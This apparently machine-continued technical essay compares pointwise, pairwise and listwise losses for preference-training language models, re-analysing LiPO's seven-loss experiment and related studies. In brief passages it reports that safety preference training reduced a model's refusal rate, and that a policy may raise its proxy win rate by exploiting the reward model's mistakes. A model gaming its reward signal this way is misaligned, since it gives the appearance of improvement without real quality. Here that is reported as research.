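and prove that, on average over votes and pairs, it differs from the first version only by a constant. This is odd at first sight, since every vote has the same target of one half. The averaging explains it. A beats D in 90% of votes, so the target for $s_A - s_D$ is $+\tfrac12$ nine times out of ten and $-\tfrac12$ once, or 0.4 on average. The scores that best fit the averages of all six pairs put A and D 0.45 apart, which is exactly the difference between their win rates. (The IPO term in the earlier split of the SPPO loss had 1 in place of ½, which only reflects a different convention for $\beta$.)

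Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, start from numerical rewards. As in DPO, subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another removes $\beta\log Z(x)$, which leaves the loss

$$\big((r_i - r_j) - (s_i - s_j)\big)^2$$

REBEL trains in rounds and measures each round's log-ratios against the previous round's policy. One response in each pair comes from that policy, and the other comes from the same policy or a fixed dataset.

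If the differences match for every pair of possible responses, the scores must equal the rewards plus some function of the prompt. As with DRO, the constraint on the probabilities then forces that function to be $-\beta\log Z(x)$. This argument does not hold when the data cover only some of the responses, as they always do.

### What "independent" means

Liu and colleagues conclude from the poor results of the pointwise losses that label values are not sufficient and that "preference information is critical". Pointwise losses are often described as treating responses independently, which is true of the formula because the gradient for A contains only A's own score and label. Under a pairwise loss, the gradient for A also depends on C's score.

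The label for each response depends on the other responses, because its win rate comes from comparisons with them. All the losses in LiPO take the same win rates as input, but the two unweighted pairwise losses and ListMLE use only the order of the win rates. They therefore use less preference information than the pointwise losses do.

It isn't true of the model either. All responses share the network's parameters, so a small gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the score of response $j$ by approximately

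$$-\eta \sum_{k} \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k}\; \nabla_\theta s_j \cdot \nabla_\theta s_k$$

If two responses are similar, their gradients $\nabla_\theta s$ point in similar directions, and training on one moves the other as well.

For squared error, the formula itself contains all the comparisons. Let $d_k = \psi_k - s_k$ be the error for response $k$, and $\bar d$ the average error in the list. Expanding the squares over all pairs gives

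$$\sum_{i<j}(d_i - d_j)^2 = (K-1)\sum_k d_k^2 - 2\sum_{i<j} d_i d_j = K\sum_k d_k^2 - \Big(\sum_k d_k\Big)^2$$

The last sum is $K\bar d$. Dividing by $K$ and rearranging,

$$\sum_{k} d_k^2 \;=\; K\,\bar d^{\,2} \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i<j}(d_i - d_j)^2$$

The left side is point-mse. Since $d_i - d_j = (\psi_i - \psi_j) - (s_i - s_j)$, the last term is IPO's regression on the difference between win rates, applied to every pair in the list. Point-mse is therefore this pairwise loss plus the level term $K\bar d^{\,2}$, which depends only on the average score and the average label.

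In the four-response example, the average error starts at 0.5, so the level term is $4 \times 0.25 = 1.0$. The squared differences sum to 0.425, and adding a quarter of that, 0.106, gives the initial loss of 1.106. In the gradients, the level term contributes −1 for every response, and the differences contribute −0.45, −0.10, 0.10 and 0.45.

So LiPO's explanation doesn't work for point-mse, which contains the preference information and a large extra term. A badly placed level is a much more likely cause of its poor results.

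### The same comparison for the sigmoid losses

A similar split relates point-sigmoid to the pairwise logistic loss, provided that the pairwise loss uses the win probabilities $\Psi_{ij}$ instead of treating the response with the higher label as a certain winner. Let $c(z) = \log(e^{z/2} + e^{-z/2})$, which is smallest at zero and rises in both directions. Then

$$-\sum_{i \ne j} \Psi_{ij} \log\sigma(s_i - s_j) = -K\sum_k \left(\psi_k - \tfrac12\right)s_k + \sum_{i<j} c(s_i - s_j)$$

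while point-sigmoid is

$$-\sum_k \left(\psi_k - \tfrac12\right)s_k + \sum_k c(s_k)$$

Guo and colleagues prove the first identity for DPO, averaged over all the responses a policy can sample. Labels enter the pairwise and point-sigmoid losses only through the win rates, and in the same way apart from the factor $K$. The other term in each loss contains no labels. It penalises gaps between scores in the pairwise loss and the distance of each score from zero in point-sigmoid. Point-sigmoid is in effect a pairwise loss that compares each response with an imaginary one whose score is fixed at zero.

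The information lost by averaging the win matrix therefore doesn't matter here, because a pairwise logistic loss that weights all pairs equally wouldn't use it.

### When the level is free

A pairwise or listwise loss fixes the gaps between the scores of labelled responses but not their average. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example where this matters. Three responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and the data compare only the first two. If the first always wins and $\beta = 0.5$, IPO requires it to be $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely as the second. A policy with probabilities of 60%, 22% and 18% satisfies this, but so does one with 0.6%, 0.22% and 99.2%, which almost always gives the third response, which nobody has judged. IPO has a unique solution only if the comparisons cover every response that the reference policy can produce.

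*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same objection to the claim that IPO keeps the policy near the reference policy. IPO controls the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, but both probabilities can still move far from their starting values.

In practice, the probabilities of preferred responses often fall during training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and study it for any convex loss on the difference between two log-probabilities, a family that includes DPO, IPO, SLiC and REBEL. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers, which rules out several usual explanations, such as conflicts between training examples. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes"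 was among the words that became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that became more likely were mainly other spellings of "yes".

The formula for a gradient step shows how a preferred response can lose probability. A DPO step raises $s_w$ and lowers $s_l$ with equal force, so the score of the preferred response changes in proportion to

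$$\left\|\nabla_\theta s_w\right\|^2 - \nabla_\theta s_w \cdot \nabla_\theta s_l$$

This is negative if the two gradients point in similar directions and the loser's is longer, because pushing the loser down then lowers the winner by more than the direct push raises it. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of the same form from the network's internal representations of the two responses, and it identifies the training pairs that cause the most displacement.

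The effect can be harmful. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs that scored highest on their measure prevented this and worked better than adding a supervised term that raises the preferred response's probability.

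Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *ECHO*. They trained Llama-2-7B with a ListMLE loss on ranked lists of four responses about driving decisions. Each response's score was its average log-probability per token, with no reference policy. The model ranked the best response first in 99.5% of 600 new lists, but when asked to write, it repeated the meaningless token "textt" in nearly every sample.

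Li and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift in the network's last hidden layer that is almost the same for every token, prompt and response. In the four collapsed models they measured, this shift alone lowered the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses by 15 to 65 per token, but moved the average margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. A fall of 15 divides a token's probability by about three million, yet the loss barely changes. Adding the shift to an untrained model reproduced the collapse, while adding random shifts of the same size did not.

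Fourteen of the 17 base models that they tested collapsed under this loss. Standard DPO produced a similar shift but no collapse, even with three times the training. Adding a reference policy to the per-token loss didn't help, so the reference policy doesn't explain DPO's stability. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how soon each loss stops pushing the scores apart. They didn't train with a pointwise loss, but one would penalize such a fall. For a 100-token response at $\beta = 0.05$, a drop of 15 in log-probability per token lowers the log-ratio score by 75 and raises its squared error above 5,000.

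Guo and colleagues propose a remedy within DPO. In their version of the loss, only the term that doesn't use labels compares responses, so that term can also cover unlabelled responses. If it covers all of them, every unlabelled response ends up with the same ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Labelled responses get a higher ratio if their scores are above average and a lower one if their scores are below average. Covering all the unlabelled responses is computationally feasible because a single "hyper response" stands for them.

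### When the loss fixes the level

A falling probability is not always a fault, since most of the reference policy's responses lose probability under the KL-penalised optimum. A pointwise loss is useful here only if it puts the level in the right place, which depends on the constant subtracted from the labels. In the four-response example, the constant affects only the level term:

| Constant subtracted from each label | Level term at the start | Gradient it adds for every response | Error on the differences |
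|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (point-mse) | 1.00 | −1.00, raising all four | 0.106 |
| 0.5 (SPPO) | 0 | 0 | 0.106 |
| 0.657 (calibrated target) | 0.10 | 0.31, lowering all four | 0.106 |

With the calibrated target, the level term counteracts the kind of drift that Li and colleagues describe, and a developer may prefer this to having no control over drift.

Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, choose another level for image generators. They convert the rewards of a list of images into softmax weights $p_i$, subtract $1/K$ from each to get $w_i$, and minimise

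$$-\sum_i w_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_i s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ measures how much better than the reference model the new model removes noise from image $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum is $s_i = K w_i / (2\lambda)$, so each image has a finite target and the targets sum to zero. Wang and colleagues call the method listwise, because each weight depends on the whole list. But once the weights are known, it is squared error on each score, so by the definition used here the loss is pointwise.

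A statistical argument favours fitting the differences between rewards rather than their absolute level. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare squared error on rewards with squared error on their differences, using the same data. They assume that the reward is the sum of a part the model can learn and an arbitrary offset for each prompt. This assumption holds for a policy, because the reward equals the log-ratio score plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, a prompt-level offset that the score can't absorb.

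When the model is one of a finite set of functions, the error bound for the pointwise loss includes a term for the offset that doesn't shrink as the data grow, while the bound for the pairwise loss has no such term. In one constructed case, fitting with the pointwise loss keeps leading to the wrong action, even though fitting with the pairwise loss leads to the right one.

For linear models, neither the pointwise nor the pairwise loss is always better. Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt removes the prompt's offset, but it also removes everything else the responses have in common. If most of the responses are alike, the differences are mostly noise, and a model that fits absolute rewards can learn more by comparing across prompts. In simulations, the advantage shifts from the pointwise to the pairwise loss as the offset grows.

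Win rates are unlikely to provide this advantage, because they average one half for every prompt, so the average carries no information. Ratings on a fixed scale could provide it. However, the theorems cover only finite sets of functions and linear models, so they do not cover language models.

### Single responses, label sizes, ties and cost

With one response per prompt, the decomposition has no pairs and the level term is the entire loss. A pairwise loss can't train on such data because it needs a second response to compare. A pointwise loss can, as KTO and DRO do, but the result depends completely on the constant. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a compromise by contrasting responses to different but related prompts. The constants of two prompts don't cancel exactly, so this works best when the prompts are similar.

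Pointwise losses are often recommended because they use label sizes, but some pairwise and listwise losses use them too. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), which ranks candidate outputs for individual users, argues that pairwise and listwise losses discard how much better one candidate is than another. This is true of the logistic loss with hard labels, the hinge loss and ListMLE, but IPO with win rates, REBEL, softmax cross-entropy and LambdaLoss all use label sizes without fixing the absolute level of the scores.

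Ties and near-ties cause the most trouble for losses that use only the order of the labels. If B and C had labels of 0.501 and 0.499, a tiny error could reverse their order. The gradient for B would then jump from −0.5 to 0.5 under the pairwise logistic loss but change by 0.004 under point-mse. When two labels are exactly equal, the pairwise logistic loss skips the pair, but ListMLE still requires one response to be ranked first. To make ListMLE less sensitive to such errors, Wu, Qian and colleagues mix the loss for the recorded ranking with the loss for the worst possible ranking. The worst ranking sorts the current scores from lowest to highest, so finding it requires a sort rather than a search through all $K!$ orders.

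*Rethinking Personalized Generation* also gives as a reason for pointwise training that its computation grows with the number of candidates $N$ instead of $N^2$. For a language model, computing the loss takes negligible time compared with running the network, and any of these losses needs only one pass per response if the code stores the scores. A list of eight responses then takes eight passes, while code that treats each of the 28 pairs as a separate example takes 56.

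Even the arithmetic needn't be quadratic for squared error on differences. Lee and colleagues use the identity

$$\frac1K\sum_{i<j}(d_i - d_j)^2 = \sum_k \left(d_k - \bar d\right)^2$$

which follows from the decomposition and requires only the average error. A developer can therefore switch between the two losses, or choose something in between, by changing the weight on the level term:

```python
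d = psi - s
gaps = sum((d - mean(d)) ** 2)       # all pairwise differences
level = len(d) * mean(d) ** 2
loss = gaps + weight * level         # 1 gives point-mse, 0 gives IPO on all pairs
```

Labelling is the larger expense, and pointwise training doesn't reduce it when the labels are win rates, which need the same 28 comparisons per list of eight responses. It reduces labelling only when people or models rate each response on its own. With a pointwise loss, a program can also process responses one at a time, whereas with a pairwise loss it needs both scores before it can calculate either gradient.

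### The record from search ranking

Web-search researchers faced the same choice of losses two decades ago, and pointwise losses did better than their reputation suggests. In 2006, David Cossock and Tong Zhang proved that a regression model with a small enough error on relevance labels also produces a ranking with nearly optimal DCG. A year later, Ping Li, Christopher Burges and Qiang Wu presented McRank, which predicts each document's relevance grade separately and ranks documents by expected grade. On large web-search datasets, McRank beat both regression and LambdaRank, an early form of LambdaLoss.

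Pairwise methods began with RankSVM in 2002, which used the hinge loss, and RankNet in 2005, which used the logistic loss. RankNet counted every misordered pair equally, whether at the top of the results or on the tenth page. LambdaRank added the DCG weights in 2006 to correct this. ListNet introduced a softmax loss over whole lists in 2007 and outperformed RankNet and RankSVM in its own experiments. ListMLE followed in 2008. According to Liu and colleagues, later work found ListMLE uncompetitive and softmax cross-entropy strongest when few documents have positive labels, as with clicks.

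This record is only partly relevant to language models. A search engine sorts the documents for one query, so the overall level of their scores doesn't matter, and adding 10 to all of them does not change the order the user sees. A policy's scores are log-probabilities, so lowering them for all the compared responses moves probability to other text.

Advertising is a closer parallel because an auction multiplies each bid by the predicted probability of a click, so it needs the actual number. In 2010, D. Sculley combined a regression loss with a pairwise loss for such tasks, and the combined loss often matched the better of the two on both ranking and prediction. In 2023, Aijun Bai and colleagues at Google showed that when sigmoid and softmax cross-entropy are combined, as is usual, generally no scores minimize both. Sigmoid cross-entropy is lowest when $\sigma(s)$ equals the click probability,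 while softmax cross-entropy is lowest when $e^s$ is proportional to it. They replaced $e^s$ with $\sigma(s)$ in the listwise loss so that the same scores could minimize both, and YouTube adopted the method for search.

Combined losses are still in use. *ModelLens* (2026), which recommends AI models for a given task, trains with pairwise, listwise and pointwise losses, using the pointwise loss to capture absolute performance. But it first standardises the scores within each group of models, which removes the group's average, so the pointwise loss mainly adds information about the size of the gaps between scores.

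## The 2024 experiment that compared seven losses

The main evidence against point-mse and point-sigmoid is one table in LiPO. Liu and colleagues trained the same model with seven losses on two tasks, and the two pointwise losses came last on both. They released the study in 2024 and published it in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

### The set-up

The first task was to summarise Reddit posts. Its dataset, TL;DR, includes 117,000 posts with summaries for fine-tuning and 93,000 human preferences between summaries written by models. The second task was to reply helpfully in a conversation. Its dataset, from Anthropic, contains 161,000 training examples, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The preferred replies were used for fine-tuning.

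For each task, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 770-million-parameter T5 policy, sampled eight responses per prompt and computed their win rates with the 11-billion-parameter reward-ranking model. All seven losses used these win rates as labels. They also shared a $\beta$ of 0.05, a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, a batch size of 32 and the Adafactor optimiser. Each run took about a day on 32 of Google's TPU-v3 chips. From each run, Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate according to the reward-ranking model.

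Both automatic measures compare the policy's response with the one in the fine-tuning data. The proxy win rate is the percentage of prompts for which the reward-ranking model ranks the policy's response higher. Since this model also supplied the labels and was used to select the checkpoint, a policy can score well by exploiting the model's mistakes. The other measure, AutoSxS, uses a separate judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2 prompted with a few worked examples. It judges each pair of responses eight times, four with the order reversed, and the verdict depends on the average.

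| Loss | Kind | TL;DR, proxy | TL;DR, AutoSxS | Helpfulness, proxy | Helpfulness, AutoSxS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (point-mse) | Pointwise | 49.43 | 39.94 | 57.55 | 21.97 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy (point-sigmoid) | Pointwise | 64.14 | 49.28 | 71.35 | 25.72 |
| Softmax cross-entropy | Listwise | 75.40 | 58.60 | 73.21 | 28.87 |
| Hinge | Pairwise | 87.23 | 67.16 | 89.68 | 42.07 |
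| Logistic (DPO on all pairs) | Pairwise | 88.52 | 67.09 | 91.11 | 44.80 |
| ListMLE | Listwise | 88.27 | 67.23 | 90.61 | 43.25 |
| LambdaLoss | Listwise | 90.60 | 68.06 | 92.60 | 47.90 |

The error margins are at most 1.2 points for the proxy and 1.8 for AutoSxS. The limited number of test prompts would alone produce margins of about this size, so they probably leave out variation between training runs. The large gaps are still too big to be noise. The last four losses are close together, softmax is well behind them, and squared error is far behind everything else. Point-sigmoid is clearly behind softmax on summaries but only slightly on dialogue.

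### Where the model started

Whether a proxy win rate of 49.43% is a failure depends on the score before preference training, which Liu and colleagues don't report. *SLiC-HF* (2023), an earlier Google paper with several of the same authors, reports that a fine-tuned T5 model of the same size won 44.96% of comparisons with the reference summaries before preference training. The judge was again an 11-billion-parameter T5 ranking model, with the same 73.23% accuracy on human preferences. So squared error probably helped a little.

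(The match isn't perfect. The *SLiC-HF* judge learned from 64,000 preferences instead of 93,000, and the policy wrote its summaries with beam search, which looks for a highly probable text instead of sampling one.)

The paper also reports that fine-tuning the model on the best of eight sampled summaries for each post raised its win rate to 65.43%, about the same as point-sigmoid's 64.14%. A hinge loss on pairs of the model's own samples raised it much further, to 86.21%. The hinge-trained model's summaries also grew from an average of 24 words to 38, compared with 28 after fine-tuning on the best samples. Some of the gain in proxy win rate may come from length, although human raters still preferred the hinge-trained model when the comparison controlled for length.

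### Liu and colleagues' explanation

Liu and colleagues write that the poor pointwise results were "as expected". Their argument has two premises:

1. A pointwise loss uses only the label value of each response.
2. Label values are not enough, because preference information is critical.

It follows that pointwise losses should do badly.

The first premise is true of the formulas, but it doesn't put the pointwise losses at a disadvantage, because win rates are also preference information. The hinge, logistic and ListMLE losses use only the order of the win rates.

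Those three losses beat all three losses that fit the values directly, by at least 11 points on the summary proxy and 16 on the dialogue proxy. This also makes the second premise hard to accept, because if the amount of preference information decided the result, those three losses should have done worse than the ones that use the values.

The results don't fit a more reasonable reading of "preference information" either, which could also mean that the loss itself should compare the scores of different responses. Softmax compares every score with all the others in the list, and it trails DPO by 13 points on summaries and 18 on dialogue. Squared error also contains the difference between every pair of responses, along with its level term. So the explanation doesn't follow as stated, though a loss that compares scores and has no level term may still be better for other reasons.

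### The unreachable level

The rival explanation is that the pointwise losses set targets too high for the policy's probabilities to reach. If so, squared error should do worse than sigmoid cross-entropy, and it does on both tasks and both measures.

The summary results also allow a rough check of the sizes of the gains. With evenly spread labels, the best policy under squared error matched the better of two samples, and the best policy under sigmoid cross-entropy matched the best of five. On average, the best of $N$ samples ranks above a share $N/(N+1)$ of all responses, which is 0.5 for one sample, 0.67 for two, 0.83 for five and 0.89 for eight. Linear interpolation between the two *SLiC-HF* results, 44.96% for a single sample and 65.43% for the best of eight, gives estimates of 53.7% for squared error and 62.5% for sigmoid cross-entropy. The actual figures were 49.43% and 64.14%. If the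 win rates were spread as narrowly as in the four-response example, the estimate for squared error would drop to about 50%.

Such close agreement is surprising for a crude estimate, and it doesn't hold for dialogue. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023), which has the same first author as LiPO and a nearly identical set-up, fine-tuned a T5 policy on the best sampled reply to each prompt. That policy had a proxy win rate of 58.21%. Point-sigmoid reached 71.35%, far more than a policy equivalent to the best of five samples should. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the results were almost the same (24.99% for the fine-tuned policy and 25.72% for point-sigmoid), so part of the extra 13 points may come from exploiting the reward-ranking model. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different versions of PaLM 2 and their set-ups weren't identical.

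Softmax is the bigger problem for the level explanation, because it has no level term and still did badly. It is also close to a control for point-sigmoid. Before training, softmax's gradient on each of eight responses is

$$\frac18 - \frac{\psi_k}{\sum_j\psi_j} = \frac14\left(\tfrac12-\psi_k\right)$$

because the labels sum to 4. This is exactly a quarter of point-sigmoid's gradient, so the two losses start in the same direction. Later in training, point-sigmoid holds each score to a fixed target while softmax leaves the average score free. The difference between their results is therefore a rough measure of what the level costs.

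| | Gap between point-sigmoid and DPO | Part of it that softmax closes |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, proxy | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| TL;DR, AutoSxS | 17.8 | 9.3 |
| Helpfulness, proxy | 19.8 | 1.9 |
| Helpfulness, AutoSxS | 19.1 | 3.2 |

By this measure, the level accounts for about half of point-sigmoid's shortfall on summaries and less than a fifth on dialogue. The comparison isn't exact, since softmax also has smaller target gaps between responses. Softmax is a worse control for squared error, because the two losses differ in both their targets and their shapes.

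### What else could have held softmax back

Liu and colleagues explain softmax's result separately, saying that it suits data with few positive labels, such as clicks, whereas sampled responses are all plausible and have sizeable labels. This probably explains part of the result, but the same reasoning applies to point-sigmoid, which has the same initial gradient apart from its scale.

The three worst losses differ from the four best in whether they fit the fractional labels or treat the higher-labelled response of each pair as a certain winner. The table shows the score difference between A and D, the best and worst responses in the running example, at which each loss would stop pushing their scores apart.

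| Loss | Has a level term | Target difference between A and D | TL;DR, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Yes | 0.45 | 49.43 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | Yes | 1.94 | 64.14 |
| Softmax cross-entropy | No | 0.97 | 75.40 |
| Hinge | No | At least 3 | 87.23 |
| Logistic | No | No limit | 88.52 |
| ListMLE | No | No limit | 88.27 |
| LambdaLoss | No | No limit | 90.60 |

LambdaLoss does use the label values, but only to weight the pairs. Every pair still has a certain winner.

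Both pointwise losses fit fractional labels, so their results could reflect the labels as much as the pointwise form. A model trained to fit the fractions learns little from a list of similar samples, while DPO treats every near-tie as a full comparison. Kim and colleagues improved DPO with fractional labels, so such labels aren't harmful in general, but theirs came from ratings and their models were much larger.

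A loss with small target differences can still have a good optimal policy. A difference of 0.97 at $\beta = 0.05$ is a log-ratio of 19, and if A, B, C and D were the only possible responses, the best policy under softmax would pick A 99.6% of the time, compared with 97% for the KL-penalised optimum. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, softmax should have been among the best losses. Its low score must come from how a real network learned from limited data, and the same problem could have hurt the pointwise losses too.

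Gradient size is a weak explanation for the differences in results between the losses. For a list of eight responses with evenly spaced labels, the initial gradient on the best response is −7 for hinge, −3.5 for logistic and −0.875 for ListMLE if the code sums the terms of each loss. Rax, the library that Liu and colleagues used, averages by default, and for pairwise losses it averages over the pairs, which gives −0.25, −0.125 and −0.875. Either way, the largest gradient is at least seven times the smallest, yet the proxy win rates of these three losses differ by less than 1.5 points on each task, apparently because Adafactor rescales the gradients.

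What Adafactor can't fix is the direction. Under squared error, most of each early step still goes into imitating the model's own samples.

### One β for seven losses

The shared $\beta$ probably favoured the pairwise losses. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* had already tested $\beta$ values of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5 with pairwise training on the summary task, and 0.05 gave the best win rate. Liu and colleagues then used 0.05 for every loss and report no separate tuning. By contrast, Matrenok and colleagues tried nine combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate for each method.

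*Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024), a later study of eight pairwise and listwise methods, suggests that using the same $\beta$ for every loss isn't quite fair, even when the losses are similar. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, the best value was 0.05 for the hinge loss and 0.1 for the other methods. With Mistral 7B, it was 0.01 for DPO on a single pair and 0.05 for the others. However, a slightly wrong value did little harm. Changing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 for DPO on all pairs lowered its win rate on the small model from 63.82% to 62.12%.

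Losses with fixed targets could be more sensitive to $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ might have helped softmax by widening its target log-ratio gaps. It is less likely to have helped squared error, whose best policy hardly changes once $\beta$ is small. The effect of using a single learning rate is also unknown. That rate was twice the one used in both earlier papers, and Liu and colleagues don't say why they changed it.

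Choosing checkpoints by proxy win rate makes the weak results harder to interpret. If a loss damages the model, the best checkpoint is an early one that is still close to the starting policy. Squared error's 49.43% could mean that training settled on a slightly better policy, as the calculation predicts, or that the policy improved briefly and then got worse. A plot of the win rate over training would show which happened.

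### The missing comparisons

Three more runs would have answered most of these questions:

- Squared error on the differences between scores, to remove the level term and nothing else. Rax has a function for this, `pairwise_mse_loss`.
- Squared error on the labels minus one half, to move the level without removing it.
- The logistic loss with the win probabilities from $\Psi$ in place of certain winners, to test the effect of fractional labels without a pointwise loss.

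The later experiments in LiPO give no further evidence about the pointwise losses, because Liu and colleagues dropped them after the first table. They trained an 11-billion-parameter policy using only three of the losses, which were DPO on all pairs, ListMLE and LambdaLoss. All three reached proxy win rates between 96% and 98.3%, and LambdaLoss's lead over DPO on summaries shrank from 2.1 points to 1.1. The human evaluation covered the same three losses, and raters chose the LambdaLoss model's summary 40% of the time, compared with 19% for DPO and 16% for ListMLE. The OpenAssistant test, which used human rankings, also left out the pointwise losses.

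The case against each pointwise loss rests on four numbers from a 770-million-parameter model, which was small even by the standards of the time. In *SLiC-HF*, the 11-billion-parameter T5 model won 62.34% of comparisons on summaries before any preference training, nearly as many as the smaller model won after training with point-sigmoid.

### Later tests of parts of the ranking

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of point-mse or point-sigmoid on win-rate labels. Other studies have repeated parts of the comparison.

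The order among the best losses does not seem robust. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* also trained on lists of eight responses, with labels from a reward model. For both Qwen2 and Mistral, LambdaLoss beat DPO trained on all pairs when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, but lost when two reward models were the judges. In LiPO, LambdaLoss had won on every measure. The Permutative Preference Alignment study tested neither softmax nor a pointwise loss.

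Softmax's poor result seems to replicate. *TPO* (2024), which trains models on trees of step-by-step solutions, compared four losses on mathematics problems with two models. Softmax was last both times, with average scores of 49.07 and 70.43, compared with 53.27 and 72.65 for the pairwise logistic loss and 54.43 and 73.36 for LambdaLoss. *TPO* calls softmax "pointwise" and concludes, much as Liu and colleagues did, that learning only the reward values is not enough. But softmax isn't pointwise. It depends only on the differences between scores, so it can't have done badly by getting their overall level wrong. If anything, this is evidence that fitting label values can itself hurt performance.

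One result, by contrast, favors squared error over a pairwise loss. *UNA* (2024) trains on several kinds of feedback. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), when the feedback is a numerical score, *UNA* fits the log-ratio score to it by squared error, which is point-mse with different labels. On AlpacaEval, after training on the HelpSteer2 dataset, this version scored 8.78, the version for binary labels 7.41 and the pairwise version 3.67. A second set of runs gave the same order, with scores of 7.87, 3.96 and 2.09. All of these scores are low. The labels were also ratings on a fixed scale, which, unlike LiPO's win rates, carry information about how good a response is in absolute terms.

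## Experiments that separate pairwise from pointwise training

LiPO compared its losses at a single $\beta$ and a single learning rate. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (first posted in 2025; ICML 2026), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues tuned both settings separately for eight methods, four pairwise and four pointwise. The pointwise methods performed about as well as the pairwise ones on summarization, but worse on chat with larger models.

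### Four pointwise losses for pairs

All eight methods train on pairs with a recorded winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, so there are no win rates or ratings. The pairwise methods are DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. ORPO is DPO with a different score, the log-odds

$$o = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. With $\ell$ for the plain log-ratio and $s = \beta\ell$, the pointwise losses for a pair are:

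| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| NCA | $-\log\sigma(s_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-s_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-s_l)$ |
| APO-Zero | $-\sigma(s_w) + \sigma(s_l)$ |
| Cal-DPO | $-\log\sigma(\ell_w - \ell_l) + \left(\ell_w - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(\ell_l + \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ |
| ASFT | $-\log\sigma(\beta o_w) - \log\sigma(-\beta o_l)$ |

Some of these losses are close to ones from earlier sections. APO-Zero is KTO with the reference point fixed at zero. ASFT is sigmoid cross-entropy with labels of 1 and 0, applied to the log-odds.

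Cal-DPO combines a pairwise term with pointwise squared-error terms. The best $\beta$ for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.0003, which puts the targets for $\ell$ at about ±1,667. At the start of training, the squared terms therefore contribute 3,333 to the size of the gradient on each log-ratio, while the pairwise term contributes 0.5. In practice, Cal-DPO is squared error on labels of 1 and 0 with one half subtracted from each, which is the same loss as SPPO when the judge assigns probabilities of 1 and 0.

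ORPO and ASFT originally had no $\beta$ and combined preference training with supervised fine-tuning in one stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the fine-tuning into a separate first stage, as in DPO, and added $\beta$. In a preliminary test with Llama 3.1 8B, the separate stage alone raised ORPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1% and ASFT's from 14.5% to 16.4%.

### Results on summaries, chat and mathematics

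For summarization, the team used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TL;DR, the Reddit posts that LiPO also used, with GPT-4o as the judge. For chat, they fine-tuned Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a set of conversations, then trained them on UltraFeedback's pairs. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. The table gives each method's best result in per cent. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length, and ArenaHard is a second chat benchmark with harder prompts.

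| Method | TL;DR, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | ArenaHard, 8B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 35.6 | 5.02 | 10.27 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.43 | 26.82 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.24 | 28.18 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.56 | 27.65 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.67 | 28.25 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.36 | 23.15 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
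| NCA | 91.8 | 10.33 | 23.21 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.62 | 23.19 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.63 | 20.82 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

On summaries, a pointwise method came first and only ASFT fell below 90%. With 500 test posts, the standard error of each figure near 91% is about 1.3 points, so the other seven methods were effectively tied. The differences were also small on chat with the 3B model. With the 8B model, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks. The same was true for Mistral 7B, although the gaps on AlpacaEval 2 were narrower (24.5% for IPO and 23.1% for SimPO, against 22.5% for Cal-DPO).

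To test the pattern, Gorbatovski and colleagues considered all 70 ways of splitting eight methods into two groups of four. For the 8B model, the split into pairwise and pointwise methods gave the largest difference in group averages on each of four measures. This gives $p = 1/70 = 0.014$, the smallest value the test can produce. The four measures come from the same eight models, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. For the 3B model, two of the measures also gave $p = 0.014$, but the length-corrected win rate had $p = 0.057$ and MT-bench showed almost no difference.

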